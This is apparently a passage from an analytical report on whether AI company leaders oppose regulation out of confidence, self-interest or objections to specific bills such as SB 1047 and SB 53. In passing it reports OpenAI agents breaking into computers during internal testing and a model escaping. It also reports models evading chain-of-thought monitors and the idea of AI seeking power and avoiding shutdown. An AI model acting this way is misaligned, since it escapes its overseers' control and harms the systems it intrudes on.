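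A historical case in Polborn's paper suggests that people in a race can still limit the risks they take. In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which was racing Nazi Germany to build an atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance were more than about three in a million. Polborn calls the precision of that figure "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Still, Compton's limit applied whatever Germany did, unlike a safety pledge that weakens when a rival is careless.

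## Do leaders oppose restraint because they expect to solve the problem?

Compton would accept a risk of about three in a million. Most AI leaders who have estimated the risk of catastrophe put it at 10% or more, tens of thousands of times higher, and their companies are still building AI. One possible reason is that they expect to reduce the risk in time, and so think a regulator or a pause would only get in the way of the people solving the problem.

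The idea that leaders oppose restraint out of confidence rests on three separate beliefs: that alignment can be solved, that somebody will solve it before a failure could be catastrophic, and that the leader's own company is the most likely to do it. A leader can hold one without the others. For example, a leader who thought alignment would take thirty years but dangerous AI would take only three should want a very long pause. If the leader thought a rival was more likely to succeed, they should consider closing their company and sending its staff to the rival.

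### Can alignment be solved?

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios without committing to any of them. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is practically impossible, and Anthropic said its job would then be to gather evidence of this and warn others.

Dario Amodei has since taken a firmer view. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thought developers could make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance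 of disaster.

Anthropic would be easier to hold to its promise to stop if the promise came with a list of findings that would trigger it. Olson (2026) noted in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei also acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. People can solve a problem they understand little about, but they have less reason to be sure that they will.

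In the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want after full reflection over what a typical human would want. But he remains very worried about future models. Developers can train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, but the problem is much harder if later models have faults that nobody can see.

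### Will it be solved in time?

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. When it announced the team, the company acknowledged that success was not guaranteed but said it was optimistic. No other developer has stated such optimism as clearly, but OpenAI dissolved the team long before the deadline.

OpenAI's chief scientist was much less optimistic by 6 September 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, distinguished two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what people ask of it. Value alignment is whether it acts decently when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. Pachocki thought value alignment mattered more in the long run, and that the main difficulty was getting a model to carry its values into situations unlike its training. Developers use two main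 methods, and he described a weakness in each:

- They can reward a model for behaving well while it learns to complete tasks. This works on average but may fail in situations that the training didn't cover. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but broke into computers anyway.
- They can shape the text a model first learns from, so that it starts out thinking like a well-behaved character. Enough later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend those good-sounding thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

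Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's values will generalize, so OpenAI depends on checking. Its main check is a monitor that reads the thoughts a reasoning model writes out before it acts. OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or punish the thoughts, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad plan.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He said GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that alignment might not improve fast enough to keep ahead of intelligence.

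He therefore thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped many would slow down voluntarily until there were shared safety standards, which he wanted governments or auditors to enforce.

Hubinger was blunter a few days later, in a reply to Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. This was a personal post, but Hubinger is one of the people at Anthropic best placed to know.

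Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Amodei didn't claim there was enough time either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. So his stated reason for not pausing in 2023 doesn't depend on confidence that a solution was close.

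The second belief has largely been reduced to a plan to have AI do much of the work. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" among OpenAI's top priorities. The company said in September that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern", Axios reported. Thousands of tireless automated researchers could make up a lot of lost time. But people would still have to judge the quality of the research, and it would come from systems whose own trustworthiness is in doubt.

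Sam Altman's approach is more gradual. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview from August, reports that he favours improving safety through real use, incident reports and constant correction over trying to work everything out in the laboratory. He thinks the experience of ChatGPT's billion users has shown that this works.

This is a good argument about harms that appear gradually and can be undone. It is also a direct reason to oppose government approval before a release, since a delay postpones the lessons. But it doesn't work well for irreversible failures. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so OpenAI couldn't have learned about that danger by waiting for customer reports.

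Altman also has a reason to think restraint could be harmful. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reported that he fears both a loss of control over AI and too much concentration of power. In the August interview, he worried that efforts to prevent a loss of control could leave power with a few companies or people. This argument is odd coming from Altman because he leads one of those companies.

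### Why each company trusts itself

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped found OpenAI that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against it. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying that a maximally curious AI would want to keep people around because they are interesting.

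All of these founders wanted an alternative to the companies already building AI, and they can't all have founded the safest one.

Amodei now argues that Anthropic lowers the total risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist, partly by getting rivals to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". This is a more modest claim than saying Anthropic is the company most likely to solve alignment. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

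This claim is true only if Anthropic improves other developers' safety enough to outweigh how much it speeds them up. Amodei concedes a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so this belief is much harder to check than a forecast with a date.

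### What odds have leaders given?

People in the industry call a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, including Musk's and Amodei's. The table adds dates and further statements.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
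| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No number, but "non-zero" | Doom, undefined |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | Declined to give a number | AI wiping out humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

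These figures measure different things. Amodei's 2023 range included people misusing AI as well as AI escaping control, so his estimate for alignment failure alone must have been lower. Hubinger counted only human extinction and set a deadline, which makes his figure more alarming than a similar one without a deadline. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), Altman said AI probably wouldn't kill us all, which could mean anything from a negligible risk to one of nearly 50%.

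The estimates are also very rough. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who gave 10–20% in August 2026, told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

The public figures may also be too low. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account, although he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the leaders' apparent confidence is partly a matter of presentation.

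### When is the risk worth taking?

Suppose building powerful AI is worth 1 if it succeeds and −10 if it causes a catastrophe, and not building it is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. This equals the value of not building it when p is 1 in 11, about 9%.

A leader who puts the risk at 5% expects a gain of 0.45 from going ahead, while one who puts it at 20% expects a loss of 1.2. They want the same things and disagree only about the odds, but the first will see a ban as a terrible waste and the second as a rescue. The estimates are little better than guesses, so honest people could easily land on either side of the break-even risk of about 9%.

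The result depends heavily on how bad catastrophe would be compared with how good success would be. If catastrophe is 100 times as bad as success is good, the break-even risk falls to about 1%. If it is only 3 times as bad, the break-even risk is 25%. People may differ about this ratio too. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and someone with that experience might value faster medical progress more than most people do. Anyone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept only a much lower risk.

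By the original calculation, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger all put the risk above the break-even point, so the simple version of the confidence explanation fails for them. It can still work if the third belief is added. Suppose AI is coming anyway and the risk is 25% without Anthropic but 20% with it. Founding Anthropic then raises the expected value by 0.55, from −1.75 to −1.2, even though everyone would be better off if nobody built AI. If Anthropic instead raised the risk by 5 points, perhaps by making the race faster, founding it would lower the expected value by 0.55. A leader who gives a high risk estimate and builds anyway therefore needs to be right about their own company's effect on the risk, because a small error can change whether founding it helps or harms.

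### The optimists go first

Honest mistakes about risk don't cancel out if the people who err in one direction are the ones who start companies. Suppose 100 would-be founders each estimate the risk of catastrophe. The true risk is 15%, and their estimates form a bell curve centered on it, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

About 12 of the 100 founders have estimates below 9% and go ahead, while the others find different work. The average estimate among those who go ahead is about 6.6%. They expect a gain of about 0.27 from building the technology, but the true expected value is a loss of 0.65. A survey of the heads of AI companies would then find about 12 people who sincerely underestimate the danger, on average by more than half.

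Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides for the rest. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

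The problem gets worse as the group grows. With the numbers above, there is a 47% chance that at least one of five potential founders goes ahead, a 72% chance with ten, and near certainty with 100. If the founders' errors were independent and they averaged their estimates before anyone acted, the average would be very close to 15% and nobody would build. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend talking to the others where possible. If that isn't possible, they say each person should allow for the likelihood that they are the one who has overestimated the benefits, or defer to what the group as a whole would choose.

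The curse also works in reverse, which gives leaders who dislike state regulation an argument. Suppose the true risk is only 5%, and 50 state regulators each make an honest estimate with a standard deviation of 3 points. If any one of them can block a model when its estimate is above 9%, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will. An executive could reasonably fear 50 separate vetoes. But this doesn't justify opposing the laws that states have considered since 2025, because even the strict Massachusetts proposal would not let the state use its evaluations to stop a model.

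Eric Van den Steen's *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) shows that something similar happens when one person chooses between several options. People overestimate some options and underestimate others, and they tend to pick the ones they overestimate. They are therefore usually too optimistic about their choice, even if they reason correctly from their initial beliefs.

Suppose each of five approaches to alignment has a 50% chance of working, and the errors in a leader's estimates of those chances have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the leader will give the approach that looks best about a 62% chance. A rival who makes separate errors will often choose a different approach and also give it about 62%. Each leader will rate the other's choice at 50% on average. So both will sincerely believe their own company is more likely to succeed, although their chances are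 equal. The third belief could therefore be common among AI leaders even if it were never true.

The selection explanation predicts that founders will give low estimates, but Musk and Amodei give high ones in the table. Perhaps the people who start AI companies believe most strongly in the technology's power, and so expect both more benefit and more danger than other people do. Selection would then affect their views of their own company more than their views of AI in general, because a person who expected their company to make things worse probably wouldn't start it.

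### Sincere but self-serving

Leaders' beliefs may also shift to suit their interests after they have taken the job. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. People look for and weigh evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want, while feeling they are being fair.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of participants the same documents from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued for $100,000. They assigned one person in each pair to the motorcyclist's side and the other to the defendant's. Each participant first guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for getting close. The pairs then tried to agree on a settlement, and lost money if they took too long.

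Some participants learned their side before they read the documents. Those on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,500 more than those on the defendant's, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Others learned their side after reading the same documents. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $6,900, and 6% of pairs failed to settle.

The participants had a financial reason to guess accurately, and nobody had asked them to use the guess to argue a case. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they took in the evidence. Like the first group, an AI leader has years of work, a reputation and often a fortune depending on the answer before each new piece of evidence arrives. The amounts at stake are also far larger than a bonus in an experiment.

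This makes it hard to separate sincerity from self-interest. Critics of AI companies often ask whether leaders really believe what they say, but a yes would not rule out self-interest. A leader might pass a lie detector test and still hold a belief because it is profitable. A self-interested belief can also be correct. The motorcyclist's side had a motive to expect a large award, and in some lawsuits the award is large.

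If selection explains leaders' optimism, they should have been optimistic from the start, whereas motivated reasoning should make them more optimistic as more comes to depend on it. Amodei's estimates of the chance that AI goes very badly don't show such an increase in optimism. He said 10–25% in 2023 and 25% in September 2025, while investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. Altman did become more reassuring as OpenAI grew, at least until 2026, though he gave no numbers to compare.

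Amodei's steady risk estimate doesn't show that his judgment is unbiased. A high estimate for the whole industry does Anthropic little harm, and may even help it if people conclude that they need a careful developer. He would lose more by giving up the belief that Anthropic makes the world safer. That is also the hardest of his beliefs to test, so there is little evidence to correct a bias in it.

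The lawsuit research offers a partial remedy. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. An AI company could do something roughly equivalent by publishing the strongest evidence that its own safety plan will fail. Pachocki's essay comes fairly close to doing this for OpenAI.

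### Are leaders more confident than researchers?

If leaders resist restraint because they are unusually confident, they should give lower estimates of risk than other experts. The largest survey suggests that they don't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The mean was 9%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

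On the numbers above, the median researcher would therefore go ahead, while Musk and Amodei would not. Both men are more worried than a typical AI researcher was in 2023. Altman and Hassabis haven't given figures to compare.

The wording of the question changed the answers. Some researchers in the survey were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans losing control of AI, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is part of the first and can't be more likely, so these answers support Hinton's remark about guessing.

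Scribner includes a chart from a more recent survey, in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely catastrophic harm was between 2025 and 2030 if developers carried on as they were. The experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. These figures are not comparable with the 5% from 2023, because a harm can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's existence. But they provide no evidence that Amodei's 25% is unusually high or low.

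Researchers' estimates aren't necessarily better than leaders'. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. An AI researcher may spend a career on computer vision without studying loss of control, whereas a company leader probably has to think about it, whether for good or bad reasons.

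### Which restraints would a confident leader resist?

A confident leader has reason to oppose a ban, which at a risk of 5% would give up an expected gain of 0.45. But that isn't necessarily a reason to oppose every rule. If a rule would reduce the expected gain by 0.05, a twentieth of what success is worth, a leader who thinks the risk is 5% should still accept it if it would also lower the risk by about half a percentage point, to 4.5%.

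Confidence is therefore a good explanation for resisting a long pause, or a regulator with the power to block releases. It fits Altman's opposition to mandatory approvals in June 2026. It also fits *The Adolescence of Technology*, written that January, in which Amodei (2026) thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. He warned that government rules could "destroy economic value or coerce unwilling actors" and could make a problem worse. He wanted limited rules at first, with stronger ones if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

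When the evidence appeared, both men shifted as the confidence explanation predicts. Amodei said that AI's growing part in building its successors and the Hugging Face breach had changed his mind by September. By November he was proposing laws with mandatory auditing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Altman wrote in September that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He also said that safety, not business pressure, had to set the pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). If leaders had used confidence purely as a pretext, they would have had less reason to abandon it, but concern for reputation after the breach could have produced the same change.

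Resistance to audits and evaluations is much harder to explain by confidence. A company that expects its models to pass should not object to checks unless they are expensive or useless. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts legislators to argue against outside evaluations every four months. Within weeks, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said publicly that alignment was unsolved and that the company's best monitoring method was becoming less useful. Whoever decided to send the letters may have been more confident than Pachocki, though probably with less reason.

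This explanation fits the treatment of safety teams worst. A leader who expects to solve alignment should protect the staff and computing power devoted to it above almost everything else. OpenAI did the opposite with its Superalignment team, less than a year into a four-year project. Neither the team's leaders, when they resigned, nor Pachocki, two years later, thought the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, which might otherwise have explained OpenAI's decision.

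Musk is a stranger case, since he has put the risk of annihilation at 20% yet defended having no safety team. If he is confident, it must be because he expects a curious AI to turn out safe more or less by itself. His company has offered little evidence for that.

The people at OpenAI and Anthropic who say most plainly that alignment is unsolved give reasons for continuing that have little to do with confidence that they will solve it. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before hostile agents break in. He also says OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that the research community as a whole should speed up. According to Coxon, researchers inside the laboratories see the dangers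 clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, and in his post he gave no assurance that the company would succeed in time, writing only that it "is trying its best".

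## Could leaders want safety and still object to these particular rules?

A leader who thinks AI could kill millions of people may still think that a particular bill would do little to prevent it. Someone who sincerely objects to a bill on these grounds should act differently from someone who wants no rules at all:

- They offer an alternative that would deal with the danger.
- They support the bill once legislators have fixed the fault.
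- They object just as strongly to a bad rule that favours their own company.

California's SB 1047 is the best case to test, because companies put their objections in writing and legislators then rewrote the bill.

### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of a California Assembly committee that it did not support SB 1047 in its current form. It promised to support the bill if legislators made every change on a long list, and said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

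The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers had to write safety plans that met certain standards, and the state could sue for large penalties if a plan fell short, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted to replace most of this with deterrence:

1. Each developer publishes a safety plan and decides what goes in it.
2. Before any harm occurs, the state acts only if the developer has no plan, ignores its plan or lies about it, or if a catastrophe is imminent.
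3. If a catastrophe happens and faults in the plan contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if somebody else misused the model.

Anthropic defended the third step by contrasting AI with laptops. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

Four weeks later, after the Assembly had amended the bill, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom. In that letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". SB 53, which replaced the vetoed bill in 2025, came closer to some of the requests and dropped another:

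| Anthropic's request | SB 1047 as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency took some of its powers | No such division |
| Let developers decide what their plans contain | Mostly, though the state could still seek court orders before any harm | Yes, but they must follow their plans |
| Make the quality of a plan count towards liability after a catastrophe | Adopted | No new liability |
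| Drop identity checks on large cloud computing customers | Kept | Absent |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not adopted | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Amodei judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but did not endorse it. This was consistent with the July letter, since legislators had made only some of the changes it requested. Someone who thinks a bill is slightly better than nothing may prefer to wait for a better one. But in the letter where he assessed the amended bill, Amodei also wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. If he believed that, he had reason to think waiting was risky.

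The better bill did arrive, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, as we would expect from a sincere objector. Its record on liability is less flattering. In 2024 Anthropic had called liability the core of its proposal, and Amodei had warned that a company subject only to transparency rules could publish a very weak plan and risk little more than public disapproval. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its plan but, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes, creates no new liability for harm. Anthropic's endorsement suggested three ways to strengthen the law, none of them liability. Anthropic got most of the deletions it wanted without the liability it had offered in exchange, and it didn't publicly object.

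### One national law or fifty

A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can set the rules for people who can't vote there. If the states' requirements conflict, the developer may be unable to obey them all.

OpenAI (2024) objected to SB 1047 mainly because it wanted federal policies "rather than a patchwork of state laws". It pointed out that the federal government is the main regulator of the telephone and the internet.

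State senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety plans and the new state board, but it objected to a state enforcing them rather than to what they required. No amendment could have satisfied OpenAI, because any version of the bill would still have been a state law.

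OpenAI also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its head office, as PYMNTS reported in *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

State laws can differ without conflicting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. California usually allows 15 days to report a serious incident, while the other two allow 72 hours. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and emergencies within 24, can meet all three deadlines. The burden would grow if more states wrote their own rules, but these three have mostly copied one another. California's SB 53 also overrode any rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that cities and counties had adopted since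 January 2025.

Anthropic also preferred a federal law but, unlike OpenAI at the time, was willing to accept a state one while Congress did nothing.

### Rules before the science, and penalties before the harm

Anthropic's best argument against detailed rules came from its own experience. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If Anthropic had trouble applying a policy it had written for its own models, a state agency might well require the wrong tests and leave the whole industry stuck with them.

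A law can avoid this problem by requiring a process and leaving the content open. The amended SB 1047 largely did this, and SB 53 does it more fully. Amodei also considered immature science a reason for some regulation, because a law could push companies to invest in safety research as well as in more powerful models. He thought prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". Two years had passed by August 2026, so this objection should now carry less weight with Anthropic than it did in 2024.

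Penalizing companies before any harm occurs raises a different problem, because a regulator has to judge whether a plan would have prevented a disaster that has never happened. An honest company could lose a lawsuit over that guess. Liability for harm that has already occurred avoids the guess because the court knows what went wrong.

But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer with $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 4% of it. If the catastrophe is bad enough, there may be no court left to hear the case. The threat of liability therefore works much better against moderately large disasters than against the ones AI leaders say they fear most. The state's remaining power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, which Amodei called "a vector for overreach", was the part of the amended bill best suited to preventing those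 worst disasters.

### Small firms and open models

Compliance costs are hardest on small firms. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, have another problem because they can't monitor or withdraw a model after releasing it. If they were liable for whatever strangers did with it, they might stop releasing models.

The text of SB 1047 already addressed most of the objection about small firms. A company that can spend $100 million training one model isn't small, and Amodei agreed that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies. SB 53 also exempts smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. A fixed computing threshold could still cover more companies as powerful computing gets cheaper, which is a good reason to update it regularly.

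The difficulty with open models is more serious. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reports that Wiener made changes for open-source developers. Under one change, developers had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. That is fair to developers, but it leaves nobody able to shut down a dangerous copy outside their control. Whether open models deserve an exemption depends on how dangerous the most capable ones are, and rewording the bill can't settle that question.

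### Expertise and power

State officials would struggle to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. OpenAI added that states would compete with the federal government for the few people qualified to do this work.

But a state can require tests without running them. SB 1047 relied on private auditors, and Amodei suggested that California could use guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. Under SB 53, officials receive reports and check that developers follow their own plans. In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. Yet the Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI opposed the next month would give that work to outside evaluators.

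Anthropic feared that the proposed Frontier Model Division would have too much power as well as too little knowledge. It thought the division's mandate was broad and vague, and that the division might harm developers "depending on its opinions or political agenda". The fear is reasonable, given how the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

Legislators met the objection only in part. They abolished the division, but an analysis by California State Assembly staff describes a Board of Frontier Models that would have overseen development in its place. SB 53 has no such board.

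Without a regulator, the power stays with the companies. Lehane made this point for OpenAI in September 2026, when he wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and that public standards should reduce the concentration of power. A regulator whose decisions can be appealed in court is probably less worrying than a few executives whose decisions can't, though a president would still be tempted to control a single federal agency that could block any model.

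### Opposition from outside the companies

People with no AI company to protect made some of the same objections. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed SB 1047. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Some of them were California politicians who had reasons to protect the state's technology industry.

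*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a fuller argument. Dean Ball, who wrote it while he was a researcher at several think tanks, has since joined OpenAI. He thought that AI could greatly increase people's capacity to do harm, that researchers don't fully understand how to control it, and that society should focus its safeguards on frontier AI.

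Ball objected to a central regulator because he thought it would adapt too slowly. He also disliked rules that apply to a model once it passes a technical threshold. The first "reasoning" models got much of their ability from a later stage of training, so thresholds designed around the earlier stage missed them even though they were clearly at the frontier. Ball preferred rules that cover the company and all its practices. SB 53 moved partly in this direction by adding a revenue test.

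His alternative works as an exchange:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to set standards for AI developers, and oversees them.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to its checks.
3. If the body certifies that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Competition between the bodies could produce better standards than one agency would, but it could also lead developers to pick the most lenient body, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose among the agencies that rated their products. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government noticing that a private body has become lax, which requires some of the expertise he thinks it lacks. A reckless developer could also stay out, though it would remain open to lawsuits.

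Anthropic and Ball proposed nearly opposite ways to make AI safer. Anthropic's 2024 proposal had few checks before a disaster and more liability afterwards, while Ball's had more checks beforehand, by private bodies, and less liability afterwards. Both approaches are coherent, so people can honestly disagree about which is better, but removing both the checks and the liability would be much harder to defend.

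OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required checks before any harm occurred. In April 2026 it backed a state bill limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. OpenAI's witness warned at the hearing against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", although a liability limit in one state would add to the patchwork. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed an overlapping law, which makes OpenAI's position less inconsistent, but someone who sincerely opposed state rules should have been as wary of this bill as of SB 1047.

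### Why not regulate uses instead?

Some people who object to rules on AI models say the law should instead govern how people use AI, for example in hospitals or banks. OpenAI made this argument about GPT-3 in its 2022 white paper for EU officials. Ball thought rules on use could become onerous and would not be enough.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that weak safety rules can make products less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and gives it some level of safety. A second firm adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

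In a simple version with made-up numbers, the developer and the second firm each earn an amount equal to the final safety level and pay the square of whatever safety they add. Without rules, each adds 0.5, so the final level is 1. If a regulator then requires the second firm to deliver a final level of at least 0.9, the product already meets the rule, but the developer can now add nothing and leave the second firm to reach 0.9 alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

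| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 from the second firm | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 from the developer | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 from the developer, 1.2 from the second firm | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the rules cover both firms, the product is safer and both earn more than they would without rules. Each firm gains if the other does more on safety, and under the law each can count on the other to do so. The numbers here assume that the firms split revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues instead let the firms bargain over the split, and they find that the backfiring persists across a wide range of conditions.

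The developer earns most when the rule covers only the second firm. A developer that says "regulate uses, not models" may believe it, but it is also asking for the arrangement that could suit it best. The finding also doesn't count against SB 1047 or SB 53, because both regulate the original developer. A rule that covers only the second firm would not apply when a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because no second firm is involved.

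### OpenAI's alternatives

In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI offered alternatives to the bill. It supported three bills in Congress: one to give the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, one to widen access to computing for research, and one to fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to do anything about catastrophic risk. OpenAI also pointed to voluntary commitments and to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five months after the letter.

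OpenAI did better during the debate over SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) offered two substitutes for California's requirements, either of which would be enough. The EU code of practice was a serious substitute because it resembled what California was considering. A safety agreement with a federal agency was much weaker. OpenAI's own voluntary agreement let an agency evaluate its models for national security risks, but such evaluations don't tell the public how a company manages catastrophic risk. A developer could have chosen the weaker substitute.

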